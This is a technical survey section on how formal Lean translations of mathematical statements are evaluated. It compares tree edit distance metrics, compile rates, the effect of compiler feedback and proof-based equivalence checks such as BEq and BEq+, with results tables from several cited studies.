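Four deletions turn the reference tree into Candidate 2's: the `a` and the `1` below `≠`, then `≠` itself, and then `∧`, whose remaining child `=` moves up to `∃`. Four is the minimum because the trees have 15 and 11 nodes. The similarity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73.

Turning the reference into Candidate 1 also takes four edits: relabeling `Even` as `=`, inserting `%` between it and `card`, and inserting the leaves `2` and `0`. Four is the minimum, because Candidate 1 has three more nodes than the reference, which requires three insertions, and no `Even`, which requires another edit. The similarity is 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. Unlike BLEU, the tree comparison ranks the faithful candidate higher, but only because its tree is larger. The harmless rewording and the lost condition are both four edits from the reference.

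### GTED

*Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases a metric on such trees. Lean first rewrites both statements in a standard form, filling in types that the writer left out, expanding abbreviations, and splitting a declaration such as `(f g : ℝ → ℝ)` into two. The program then builds the trees and looks for the sequence of edits with the smallest total weight that turns one into the other.

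GTED generalizes tree edit distance by allowing any chosen set of tree transformations, each with its own cost. The distance is the lowest total cost of a sequence of transformations that turns T₁ into T₂. If the only transformations are deleting, inserting and relabeling, each at cost 1, this is the ordinary tree edit distance. The researchers added one transformation, variable renaming, because `P x` for all x and `P y` for all y are the same claim. Their implementation does not yet track scope (which quantifier a variable belongs to), so it can confuse two variables that share a name.

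Four Lean experts labeled the test data, which consisted of 205 translations of miniF2F problems and 93 of ProofNet exercises, all produced by one model. With the best cut-off, GTED reached an accuracy of 70.7% and a kappa of 0.44 on miniF2F, compared with 68.3% and 0.37 for BLEU. The gap in accuracy amounts to five translations. On ProofNet, each metric judged 65 of the 93 translations correctly, and the kappas were 0.402 for GTED and 0.398 for BLEU. GTED's clearer advantage was that its results changed little over a wide range of cut-offs, while BLEU came close to its best kappa only within a narrow range.

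### TransTED

GTED still penalizes the difference between x + y and y + x. Liu, Zhu and colleagues address this in ASSESS with TransTED, which uses Lean to transform the statements before counting edits.

The program joins the two statements P and Q with an equals sign and gives Lean the goal P = Q. It first runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a result that proves the goal directly. If this fails, the program looks for tactics that replace the goal with an equation that implies it. One tactic removes a function that both sides share, since f(x) = f(y) follows from x = y. Another removes a quantifier from the front of both sides. The most general one, `rw?`, proposes rewrites based on library lemmas, and the program tries the first five. Candidate 1 needs only one such rewrite, because Mathlib has a lemma that n is even exactly when n % 2 = 0.

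After each step, the program computes the tree edit distance between the two sides and prioritizes steps that reduce the distance. If it proves the equation, the distance is 0 and the similarity is 1. Otherwise, it stops when its search tree has 32 nodes or after ten minutes, and returns the smallest distance it has found.

One ProofNet exercise is to prove that the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. The candidate lists the variables and hypotheses in a different order from the reference and reverses the factors of the product. The plain tree similarity is 0.24, and TransTED raises it to 1. In a miniF2F problem about the sum 2010 + … + 4018, the reference introduces a variable s and a hypothesis that s equals the sum, whereas the candidate writes the sum directly into the conclusion. The statements are equivalent, but no tactic in the set removes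 this difference, so the score stays at 0.17.

A problem with TransTED's definition is that the ideal distance between the group statement and Candidate 2 is 0, because equivalent statements are equal in Lean and all theorems are provably equivalent. In practice, the measured distance stays above 0 because the search is unlikely to find a proof of the group statement, so a better search would make the problem worse.

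### Results on EPLA

Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared TransTED with six other metrics on EPLA, using the labels for equivalence. Definitional equality accepts a pair if Lean can reduce both statements to the same expression by unfolding definitions. BEq tries to prove each statement from the other with a restricted proof search. The LLM vote is the majority of 16 answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This report adds the first row of the table, calculated from the published counts.

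| | miniF2F: precision | recall | accuracy | kappa | ProofNet: precision | recall | accuracy | kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 73.9% | 100% | 73.9% | 0 | 58.7% | 100% | 58.7% | 0 |
| Exact match | 100% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 0.05 | 100% | 3.7% | 43.5% | 0.03 |
| BLEU | 82.3% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 0.26 | 72.3% | 43.9% | 57.2% | 0.18 |
| LLM vote | 91.0% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 0.14 | 66.7% | 45.1% | 54.6% | 0.12 |
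| Definitional equality | 97.1% | 32.6% | 49.5% | 0.19 | 86.2% | 10.3% | 46.4% | 0.07 |
| BEq | 98.6% | 45.8% | 59.5% | 0.29 | 98.8% | 32.8% | 60.3% | 0.28 |
| TED | 84.5% | 72.0% | 69.56% | 0.31 | 66.1% | 81.6% | 64.7% | 0.23 |
| TransTED | 88.0% | 69.1% | 70.16% | 0.35 | 68.5% | 82.0% | 67.31% | 0.30 |

TransTED has the highest accuracy and kappa of the seven metrics on both parts. On the miniF2F part, however, accepting every candidate would be more accurate, because 614 of the 831 candidates are equivalent to their references. Kappa is the fairer measure here, and TransTED's kappa is higher than BEq's by 0.06 on one part and 0.02 on the other.

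Even this lead partly reflects how the researchers chose the cut-offs. BEq has no similarity cut-off, but for BLEU, TED and TransTED they tried every cut-off on the labeled data and reported the one with the highest kappa. A user with new, unlabeled statements can't do that, and the best value varies widely between datasets. For TransTED it was 0.61 on miniF2F and 0.38 on ProofNet. Liu, Zhu and colleagues recommend calibrating the cut-off for each domain.

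The two metrics also make different kinds of mistakes. On ProofNet, TransTED accepted 92 of the 172 candidates that were not equivalent, while BEq accepted one. BEq rejected 164 equivalent candidates, while TransTED rejected 44. Someone filtering training data to keep out wrong statements would choose BEq despite its lower kappa.

The transformations add little accuracy on miniF2F, where TransTED judged five more pairs correctly than plain TED. On ProofNet it judged eleven more correctly. The transformations also raised the average time per pair from 1.2 to 51 seconds on miniF2F and from 1.3 to 131 seconds on ProofNet. BLEU took about a hundredth of a second per pair.

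One of the errors that Liu, Zhu and colleagues discuss deserves a second look. The exercise asks for a proof that

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j), with j running from 1 to n.

In the reference, the index i runs from 0 to n − 1 and appears in the formula unchanged, while the candidate writes j + 1 in place of i. TransTED gives the pair 0.81, well above the cut-off. The researchers count this as a false positive because the statements are not equivalent, but the error is in the reference. For n = 1 and a = b = 1, the reference becomes 1 ≤ 0, since its only index is 0 and Lean defines division by 0 as 0. The candidate shifts the index correctly and is faithful to the exercise, so the high score happens to be right as a judgment of faithfulness.

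### Small edits and large changes of meaning

A better cut-off would not remove all the errors on EPLA. The next table adds two more versions of the group statement, one that renames the variable a to x and one that replaces `∃` with `∃!`, which makes the statement false. The tree scores are for plain TED.

| Change to the reference | Faithful | BLEU | Tree edits | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
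| `card G % 2 = 0` for `Even (card G)` | yes | 0.72 | 4 | 0.78 |
| x for a | yes | 0.68 | 4 | 0.73 |
| `a ≠ 1` omitted | no | 0.80 | 4 | 0.73 |
| `∃!` for `∃` | no | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 |

The false statement scores highest on both metrics, so any cut-off that accepts either faithful version also accepts the false one. The problem is worse for longer statements because a single wrong symbol lowers the tree similarity by 1/15 in this statement but by only 1/150 in one ten times as long.

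Giving dangerous edits more weight does not solve this, because the same edit can change the meaning of one statement but not another. For example, "|x| ≤ ε for every ε > 0" and "|x| < ε for every ε > 0" both mean that x is 0, so replacing ≤ with < is harmless there. But the same edit turns "0 ≤ x² for every real x", which is true, into "0 < x² for every real x", which fails at x = 0. No fixed weight for this edit is right in both cases. Whether it matters depends on what follows from the rest of the statement, which takes a proof to establish. TransTED supplies one when its search succeeds, but otherwise its score is again a count of edits.

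A graded score is more useful for deciding what a person should read first. Liu, Zhu and colleagues observe that TransTED's false positives are typically near misses, such as a candidate that lacks one minor hypothesis, and that an expert can often repair these quickly. The transformed pair also shows the expert where to look. In the exercise about sums, the search ended with two expressions that differed only in i and j + 1, and a reviewer who compared them with the source would have found the mistake in the reference. The expert still has to read the statements, because a missing hypothesis that looks minor can make a theorem false, as it did for the matrix groups.

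Similarity can also help choose among several translations of the same source without a reference translation. *Self-BLEU*, one of the selection methods in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), compares a model's samples with one another and selects the one most similar to the rest.

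## Compile rates

Many of the samples that Self-BLEU chooses from are not valid Lean, and Lean can reject those automatically. A system's *compile rate*, or type-check rate, is the share of source statements for which its candidate type-checks. Computing it requires no reference statement, reviewer or language model, and a given version of Lean and Mathlib always gives the same result for the same candidate.

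### What Lean does with a candidate

Lean first parses the candidate's text, building a syntax tree from the grammar of the language and the notation of the imported libraries. Parsing fails if the text is missing a parenthesis or uses Lean 3 syntax, such as `λ x, x + 1`, which has a comma where Lean 4 requires an arrow.

Lean then interprets the tree. Every name must refer to a variable in the statement or to an object in the library. Candidate 3 fails here because `Group.HasEvenOrder` refers to neither. Poiroux and colleagues show a similar failure, in which a model invented a type called `IrratNum` for irrational numbers.

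Lean infers the type of every expression. In `a ≠ 1`, where a is an element of a group G, `1` has to be the identity of G, not the number 1. Lean rejects expressions whose types do not fit, such as `Even G`. But inference can produce an unintended statement without any error. If the square root of a real number x is written as `x ^ (1/2)`, Lean treats the exponent as a natural number, rounds 1/2 down to 0, and gets the constant 1.

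Symbols such as `*` and `⁻¹` depend on an algebraic structure, which Lean has to search for. For `a⁻¹` it finds `[Group G]`. If the candidate had `[Monoid G]` instead (a monoid is like a group, but its elements need not have inverses), the search would fail and the candidate would not compile. A successful search may still find the wrong structure. Zhang and colleagues describe a translation by Claude Opus 5.5 that counts the essentially different commutative groups with n elements. It represents each group as a multiplication on `Fin n`, the type of numbers from 0 to n − 1. But `Fin n` already has a multiplication, and Lean used that one when comparing the groups. All groups of the same size therefore count as the same, and the theorem gives a count of one for every n, although there are two such groups with four elements.

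If there are no errors, Lean accepts `sorry` in place of the proof, adds the theorem and prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". Poiroux and colleagues count this warning as a pass and any error message as a failure.

At no point does Lean see the source statement. A theorem that asserts only `True` compiles, and Zhang and colleagues found such placeholders among real outputs, along with tautologies and contradictory hypotheses. Other errors are smaller. One exercise in ProofNet asks for a proof that r + x is irrational if r is a nonzero rational number and x is irrational. A model translated it as follows:

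```lean
theorem exercise_1_1a (hr : r ≠ 0) (hi : Irrational x) :
    Irrational (r + x) := by sorry
```

The candidate never declares r. Under the default settings at the time, Lean automatically declared single-letter variables like this and inferred their types, so the omission did not cause an error. Nothing in the candidate requires r to be rational. If Lean infers that r is real, as the sum with x suggests, then r = −√2 and x = √2 are a counterexample to the theorem.

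Another compiling candidate states that every ideal of the ring of real 2 × 2 matrices is either zero or the whole ring. This is false because, in a noncommutative ring, Mathlib's `Ideal` means a *left* ideal, which only has to be closed under multiplication from the left. The matrices whose second column is zero form a left ideal that is neither zero nor the whole ring. Lean cannot detect this error, and the human reviewers apparently missed it too, since Poiroux and colleagues object only to a superfluous variable.

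### Names, versions and context

One wrong name is enough to make Lean reject a candidate. Mathlib's contributors keep changing the library, and Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, note that models trained on older versions write names that are out of date or no longer exist. The same candidate can therefore compile in one study and fail in another. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) uses Lean 4.15, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a release candidate of Lean 4.22. Compile rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same versions of Lean and Mathlib.

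The rate also depends on how researchers prepare the candidates. Poiroux and colleagues replace each theorem's name with a dummy, because a name that Mathlib already uses would cause an error, and they remove any proof the model added. Some models don't follow the requested format. When Zhang and colleagues asked two models built for proving theorems to write only a statement, the models often produced proof attempts, malformed declarations or no statement at all.

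Missing context can lower the rate even more. Poiroux and colleagues collected 619 statements from six research-level formalization projects, each with its own definitions. GPT-4o produced a compiling candidate for 10.6% of the statements when given only the English, and for 51.4% when the prompt also included the earlier contents of the Lean file, without proofs.

### Typecheck@k

*Typecheck@k* is the share of source statements for which at least one of k sampled candidates compiles. With k = 1 it is the ordinary compile rate. If a model has produced n samples for a statement and c of them compile, a random choice of k samples includes a compiling one with probability

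1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Averaging this over all statements gives Typecheck@k. If 5 of 50 samples compile, for example, the probability is 10% for k = 1 and 69% for k = 10.

Poiroux and colleagues varied the number of samples on half of their corrected ProofNet. The compile columns below correspond to Typecheck@k. For the "correct" columns, the researchers used Self-BLEU to select one compiling candidate per statement and then read it. Llemma-34B is an open model trained on mathematical text.

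| Samples | GPT-4o: compiles | correct | Llemma-34B: compiles | correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 34.4% | 55.2% | 14.8% |
| 20 | 55.7% | 38.8% | 78.7% | 25.7% |
| 50 | 65.6% | 44.8% | 89.6% | 29.5% |

With 50 samples per statement, Llemma-34B generates at least one candidate that compiles for nearly nine statements in ten, but only a third of its selected candidates are correct. A high Typecheck@k shows that a model can write valid Lean about a topic given enough samples, but the score can rise substantially even when most of the additional candidates are wrong.

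### Two outputs that compile and are wrong

The translation agent of Zhang and colleagues produced the matrix-group statement described earlier. Its hypotheses and conclusion, in shortened form, are:

```lean
(hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
(hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G
```

Here G is a nonempty set of real n × n matrices. Mathlib defines multiplication and an inverse for all such matrices, so the statement type-checks. It is false, though, because Mathlib sets A⁻¹ to 0 for singular A, which makes {0} a counterexample. If the agent had drawn G's elements from `GL (Fin n) ℝ`, Mathlib's type of invertible matrices, the type would have guaranteed the missing invertibility condition.

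The second output is the statement about logarithms of an analytic function g on a domain Z. The agent wrote its loop condition like this:

```lean
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x, ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x),
    Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The code introduces a loop γ in Z but never uses it, so γ₀ can be the constant loop, `Path.refl`. The last line also places both loops in the whole complex plane, where every loop can shrink to a point, instead of in the plane without 0, as the source does. The condition would therefore still be empty if γ₀ were the image of γ.

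A faithful version must apply g to the loop γ, which in Lean requires a proof that g is continuous and never 0 on Z. The phrase "there exists a γ₀" avoids the need for this proof, which may be why the agent used it.

### The gap in eight systems

The *compile–faithfulness gap* is the share of statements whose translation compiles minus the share whose translation is also accepted as faithful. Zhang and colleagues measured it on their 227 university-level statements, automatically accepting a translation as faithful when two language-model judges agreed that it was. This criterion rejects some faithful translations, so they also estimated how much of each gap consists of real translation errors. They used the human majority vote for their own agent. For the other seven systems, which translated each statement in one attempt without tools, two newer language models reviewed the rejected translations.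 On translations that people had labeled, this review missed about one error in six.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap (points) | Real errors (points) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 81% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 96% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 97% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 88% |
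| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 100% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 78% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 33% |

The two Kimina models and StepFun-Formalizer translated 217 of the statements. Real errors make up most of the gap for every system except Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose gap is three translations, one of them wrong.

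The gap between the compile rate and the acceptance rate does not rank the systems by quality, so a reader needs both rates. Because the gap cannot exceed the compile rate, it is always small for a system whose translations rarely compile. Kimina-Prover's gap is only 6.5 points, but more than half of its compiling translations are wrong. The agent has the largest gap but also by far the most accepted translations.

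For two newer models, most of the gap between the compile rate and the judge's acceptance rate comes from the judge's mistakes and defective textbook statements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements in one attempt. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model, leaving gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points. The review found only one real error among Astra's 25 rejected translations and three among Opus's 29, which account for 0.4 and 1.3 points. For these models, the compile rate may be closer than the judge's figure to the true share of faithful translations. However, nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

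### When the compiler guides the system

Systems can also use the compiler's feedback while they are translating. The agent of Zhang and colleagues can get a draft from Herald, a model trained for translation into Lean; look up names in Mathlib and search the web; and send its candidate to Lean and read the error messages. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on all 227 statements with each of the eight combinations of these three kinds of tools, from none to all three. The table gives the number of statements.

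| Other tools | No feedback: compiles | accepted | Lean feedback: compiles | accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 203 | 127 |
| Drafts | 65 | 56 | 207 | 122 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 189 | 132 |
| Drafts and search | 121 | 84 | 198 | 131 |

Averaged over the four rows, feedback raises the share of translations that compile by 49.3 percentage points (112 translations) and the share accepted by 27.2 points. The other 22.1 points, 45% of the gain in compilation, are translations that compile but fail the semantic criterion. If the judges wrongly rejected about a fifth of these, as with the full agent, the true figure is closer to 18 points.

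Feedback is still the most useful tool by a wide margin. With feedback as the model's only tool, 90 statements gained an accepted translation and 8 lost one. Most of the new wrong translations are therefore for statements that previously had no accepted translation.

The agent's stopping rule explains part of the problem. A run ends when Lean first reports a pass, when the agent declares success, or after 24 steps. The prompt includes an instruction to check that the statement is faithful, but the program does not enforce it, so a repair that deletes the difficult condition can end the run just as one that preserves the meaning can. In one published run on a statement about polynomials, the repair preserved the meaning. The agent looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant` and then wrote the condition as "the degree is not 0", which is a correct way to say that a polynomial isn't constant.

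A long run is a sign that the translation may be wrong. Across the four configurations with feedback, the criterion accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements and runs that never produced valid Lean probably account for some of this drop.

Search reduces the problem somewhat. With feedback, adding search lowers the compile rate by 5.1 points and the gap by 8.1, while the 3.1-point change in accepted translations is within the margin of error. Choosing among the four configurations by compile rate alone would favor feedback with drafts and no search, which has the fewest accepted translations, although the differences in acceptance are too small to be conclusive.

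The group's earlier preprint reports the same experiment on 400 statements from the same four textbooks. Its published rates imply that feedback raised the compile rate by 52.4 percentage points, with 20.1 of those points coming from statements that compiled but failed the criterion. This is only a limited replication because the textbooks and tools overlap.

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test on 300 competition problems. A system based on the model Qwen3.6-27B had up to five rounds to repair its formal statements using only Lean's error messages. When the system also had a written solution to each problem, its compile rate rose from 68.0% to 95.0%, and the share of statements that both compiled and passed a language-model judge rose from 52.7% to 75.0%. Less than a fifth of the gain in compile rate came from statements that failed the judge.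 Without the solutions, the compile rate rose from 62.0% to 95.7%, but the share that also passed the judge rose only from 29.7% to 42.7%, so more than 60% of the gain came from statements that failed the judge.

These results suggest that compiler-guided repair is safer when the system already has the exact claim it must state. But the second figure probably overstates the damage. Nearly all of the problems ask for an unknown answer, and Hirtz and colleagues found that the judge tended to reject translations that assert that an answer exists without naming it, even legitimate ones.

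### Filtering without feedback

Poiroux and colleagues sampled 50 candidates per statement, discarded those that did not compile, and used Self-BLEU to choose among the rest. They did not show the model the compiler's messages. On the test half of ProofNet, this method raised GPT-4o's human-judged accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a model whose first attempts already compile 95% of the time has much less to gain.

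An experiment on the other half separates the effect of the filter from that of the selection. The first column gives results for the ordinary single output, which the model generates by always picking the most likely next token.

| | Single output | Self-BLEU, no filter | Filter, random choice | Filter and Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 28.4% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Llemma-7B | 8.7% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 23.5% |

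For GPT-4o, nearly all of the improvement comes from the filter. For the much weaker Llemma-7B, selecting among the candidates that compile also matters, because more of them are wrong.

Filtering by whether a translation compiles, like compiler feedback, adds both correct translations and wrong ones that compile. On the test half, filtering raised GPT-4o's compile rate from 42.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 27.2 points, while accuracy rose by 14.1 points. The other 13.1 points, 48% of the gain in compile rate, are wrong translations that compile. That share is close to the 45% in the tool experiment.

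Filtering improves accuracy because a candidate that doesn't compile already counts as wrong, so replacing it can only help. Suppose a share c of a model's samples for some statement compiles, and a share q of those is faithful. A random sample is correct with probability cq, and a random compiling sample with probability q. With c = 40% and q = 70%, the filter raises the chance of a correct translation from 28% to 70%. It doesn't change q, because it doesn't separate faithful compiling candidates from unfaithful ones. The statements that gain a compiling translation through filtering are those on which the model seldom writes valid Lean, and q is probably lower for them. That would explain why the correct share of GPT-4o's compiling outputs fell from 72% to 64%.

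With feedback, q can change because the model rewrites its statement in response to error messages. Some rewrites correct a name and others drop a condition, and Lean accepts both.

Compiling is weaker evidence that a translation is faithful when the system used compiler feedback to write it. In the tool experiment, 83% of the compiling translations that GPT-5.2 wrote without tools met the criterion, compared with 63% of those it wrote with Lean's feedback.

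## Proving a candidate equivalent to a reference

If a candidate type-checks and a reference statement exists, Lean can also help compare the two. A program tries to prove the candidate assuming the reference, then the reference assuming the candidate. If both attempts succeed, the statements are logically equivalent, even if they are written differently.

### Any two theorems are equivalent

This test can accept incorrect candidates because any two theorems are provably equivalent. In an example from Li and colleagues, a prover can derive "√2 is irrational" from "5 is prime" by ignoring the assumption and proving directly that √2 is irrational.

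Candidate 2, which omits the condition a ≠ 1 from the group statement, shows how this affects a metric. The reference, `even_order`, yields it at once:

```lean
theorem candidate_2 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (h : Even (Fintype.card G)) : ∃ a : G, a = a⁻¹ := by
  cases' even_order h with a ha
  exact ⟨a, ha.2⟩
```

The proof that the reference implies Candidate 2 takes the element a from the reference and drops the condition a ≠ 1. In the other direction, Candidate 2 gives an element that equals its own inverse, but that element may be 1, so it doesn't help to find another one. A prover has to prove the reference from scratch. It could pair each element with its inverse, or it could use Cauchy's theorem from Mathlib, which implies that every finite group of even order has an element a ≠ 1 with a² = 1. Neither proof uses Candidate 2, but Lean would accept either as a proof that Candidate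 2 implies the reference.

False statements cause the same problem, since anything follows from them. An unlimited prover would therefore accept any two true statements as equivalent, and any two false ones, as long as the axioms are enough to prove or disprove them. The metric is useful only if something keeps the prover from proving the theorems themselves.

*ProofBridge* requires a Lean proof of the plain biconditional, candidate ↔ reference. This condition does not exclude Candidate 2, so the check rejects it only when the prover is too weak to prove the biconditional.

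E3, the checker from *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024), works only on Euclidean geometry, the subject of the paper's benchmark, LeanEuclid. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. To test whether P implies Q, E3 gives the solver the axioms, P and the negation of Q. If they contradict one another, the implication holds. This needs no language model, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues could not run E3 on their ProofNet pairs because it handles only geometry. Even within geometry, any two theorems pass as equivalent if the solver can prove both from the axioms.

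### Definitional equality

The strictest alternative allows no proof. Two Lean expressions are *definitionally equal* if they become the same expression when Lean applies its built-in conversion rules. These rules rename bound variables, unfold definitions, apply functions to their arguments and carry out recursive computations.

The result can depend on details that mathematicians would usually ignore. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. So n + 0 reduces to n, but 0 + n does not reduce when n is a variable, because neither rule applies unless n is given as 0 or a successor. Proving that 0 + n equals n requires induction.

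Candidate 1 also fails this test. Mathlib defines `Even n` as "n = r + r for some r", and no conversion rule turns that into `n % 2 = 0`. Of the 200 labeled pairs from Liu and colleagues, 70 are equivalent, and definitional equality accepted only 8 of those.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) uses a slightly looser version to compare whole files of definitions and theorems with a reference file. Its checker matches two theorem statements if they are definitionally equal or if Lean's `grind` tactic can prove them equal by *congruence closure*, which repeatedly replaces equals with equals. The checker also has rules for definitions, which are neither true nor false, so a prover can't assume one and derive another. It reduces the bodies of two definitions as far as possible and compares the results. For types defined by a list of constructors, the two lists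 must match.

### BEq

BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence, adds a limited amount of proof to definitional equality. Let R be a set of tactics, and write Q ⇒ P if tactics from R can turn Q into a statement that is definitionally equal to P. Then

P and Q are BEq-equivalent if and only if Q ⇒ P and P ⇒ Q.

If R is empty, this is definitional equality. Liu and colleagues reason that people call two statements equivalent when a brief argument leads from one to the other, so a short proof with simple tactics should match human judgment. Their program tests Q ⇒ P as follows:

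1. It gives Lean the statement Q as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and sets P as the goal.
2. It runs the search tactic `exact?`, which can use Q as well as the library.
3. If this fails, InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, writes several proofs. The prompt contains five worked examples and allows eleven tactics: `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`.
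4. The direction succeeds if Lean accepts at least one proof that uses Q.

The program then exchanges P and Q and repeats the test. For Candidate 1, whose hypothesis h is `card G % 2 = 0`, two lines are enough:

```lean
have h' : Even (Fintype.card G) := by exact?
exact even_order h'
```

The first line uses a library lemma to convert the hypothesis, and the second applies the reference. The opposite direction works the same way.

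The rules do not strictly exclude Candidate 2. A proof using Cauchy's theorem can stay within the eleven allowed tactics, and an extra line that mentions Candidate 2 without using it could pass a check for its name. The metric will probably still reject Candidate 2, because a 20-billion-parameter model is unlikely to find such a proof in a few attempts.

Liu and colleagues varied the restrictions on their 200 pairs. In the last two rows of the table, the model had 16 randomly sampled attempts.

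| Allowed proofs | Directions required | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 70) | Other pairs accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact?` alone | one | 48 | 16 |
| `exact?` alone | both | 47 | 0 |
| Eleven tactics | both | 51 | 0 |
| All tactics | both | 51 | 3 |

Requiring both directions removes all 16 errors but also one correct acceptance. The language model adds only four pairs to those that `exact?` finds. Allowing every tactic adds no correct acceptances and three wrong ones, although these three did not occur when the model used beam search instead of random sampling.

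The same researchers had people check about 100 further translations from each of six experiments. BEq accepted none of the 310 that were not equivalent to their references. It accepted 76 of the 108 equivalent ones on ProofNet (70%) and 158 of 162 (98%) on Con-NF, a benchmark the researchers made from a Lean proof that a certain set theory is consistent. A language model wrote Con-NF's English statements from the Lean code, so they probably follow the formal wording closely and leave a translator fewer choices.

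To score a translation system, they define *BEq@k* as the share of source statements for which at least one of k candidates is equivalent to the reference:

BEq@k = (1/N) Σᵢ max over j ≤ k of [candidate j for statement i is BEq-equivalent to reference i].

Here N is the number of statements, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On ProofNet, their own translation model scored 12.3% on BEq@1 and 18.2% on BEq@8. They estimated from the human checks that 18.9% of its single attempts were correct, so BEq@1 missed about a third of the correct translations.

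A BEq@8 score of 18.2% doesn't mean that a user would get a correct translation that often, because finding the right candidate among the eight requires the reference, which a user doesn't have. A larger k also gives a metric more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 1% of unfaithful candidates, it will accept at least one of eight independent ones nearly 8% of the time.

### Transitivity and bounded search

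An equivalence relation has to be *transitive*, meaning that if P is equivalent to Q and Q to S, then P is equivalent to S. Liu and colleagues argue that BEq is transitive because proofs can be chained. If one list of tactics turns S into Q and another turns Q into P, running them in order turns S into P.

The argument is correct if proofs can have any length. But the actual program makes a limited number of attempts, so it may find both short proofs and miss the long one that combines them. The long proof is hard to find partly because Q, its natural halfway point, doesn't appear in the problem. The program can therefore prove that two candidates are each equivalent to the reference and still fail to prove that they are equivalent to each other.

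Removing the limit on the search would restore transitivity, but it would make the metric useless because all theorems would be equivalent again. The tactic `exact` accepts any complete proof, so the eleven tactics are enough to prove every theorem in Mathlib. The list of tactics makes some proofs longer and harder to find, but most of the restriction comes from the search limit.

This matters mainly when someone uses the test to sort many candidates into groups, because scoring candidates against one reference treats each comparison separately.

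### BEq_L and BEq+

BEq uses a model that needs a GPU, and its results can change with the model or the sampling. Poiroux and colleagues therefore built two versions of BEq that run on a CPU and follow a fixed procedure.

*BEq_L* uses only `exact?`. For each direction, it accepts a proof only if the proof uses the other statement, since `exact?` might otherwise prove the goal from an unrelated library theorem.

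*BEq+* tries further strategies when BEq_L fails. To derive t₂ from t₁, it goes through these steps:

1. Run BEq_L, and stop if it succeeds.
2. Match the conclusions. `apply` works if the conclusion of t₁ fits the goal exactly, and leaves the hypotheses of t₁ to prove. `convert` also works if the two conclusions are merely similar, and adds each difference as a new goal. BEq+ tries `convert` at six depths, which determine how finely it splits the conclusions. It then attacks the remaining goals with four closing tactics: `tauto` for propositional logic, `simp_all_arith!` for simplification and linear arithmetic, `noncomm_ring` for identities in rings, and `exact?`.
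3. Add the conclusion of t₁ as a new fact, prove the hypotheses that this requires, and try to close the main goal with the help of the new fact.
4. If nothing has worked, report failure.

Candidate 1 passes in step 2. Its conclusion matches the reference's, so `apply` leaves only the goal that the order of G is even, and `exact?` can derive this from `card G % 2 = 0`. For Candidate 2, `convert` can reduce the problem to showing that "a ≠ 1 and a = a⁻¹" is equivalent to "a = a⁻¹", which is false for a = 1. The closing tactics are too weak to prove the theorem from scratch, so the candidate should fail.

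On ProofNetVerif's 3,752 labeled candidates, BEq_L had 100.0% precision and 30.9% recall, and BEq+ had 98.0% precision and 48.3% recall. BEq+ accepted about 550 of the 1,142 faithful candidates and about 11 of the 2,610 unfaithful ones. Poiroux and colleagues also divided the candidates into three groups of similar size by the length of the reference.

| Length of reference | BEq_L recall | BEq+ recall | BEq+ precision |
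|---|---|---|---|
| Under 115 characters | 39.9% | 62.5% | 97.1% |
| 115 to 165 characters | 28.2% | 41.0% | 99.2% |
| Over 165 characters | 17.2% | 29.6% | 100.0% |

Long statements have more parts, and a single part that the tactics can't match is enough for a rejection. If a pair has ten parts and the tactics independently have a 90% chance of matching each, they match all ten only about 35% of the time. A translation system will therefore tend to score lower on a benchmark with longer statements even if it translates them equally well.

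Recall also depends on where the candidates come from. `exact?` alone found 67% of the equivalent pairs in the sample of Liu and colleagues, compared with 31% in the larger ProofNetVerif. One likely reason is that half of the candidates in the smaller sample came from a model that was given the library definitions used in the reference, so its translations would tend to resemble the references.

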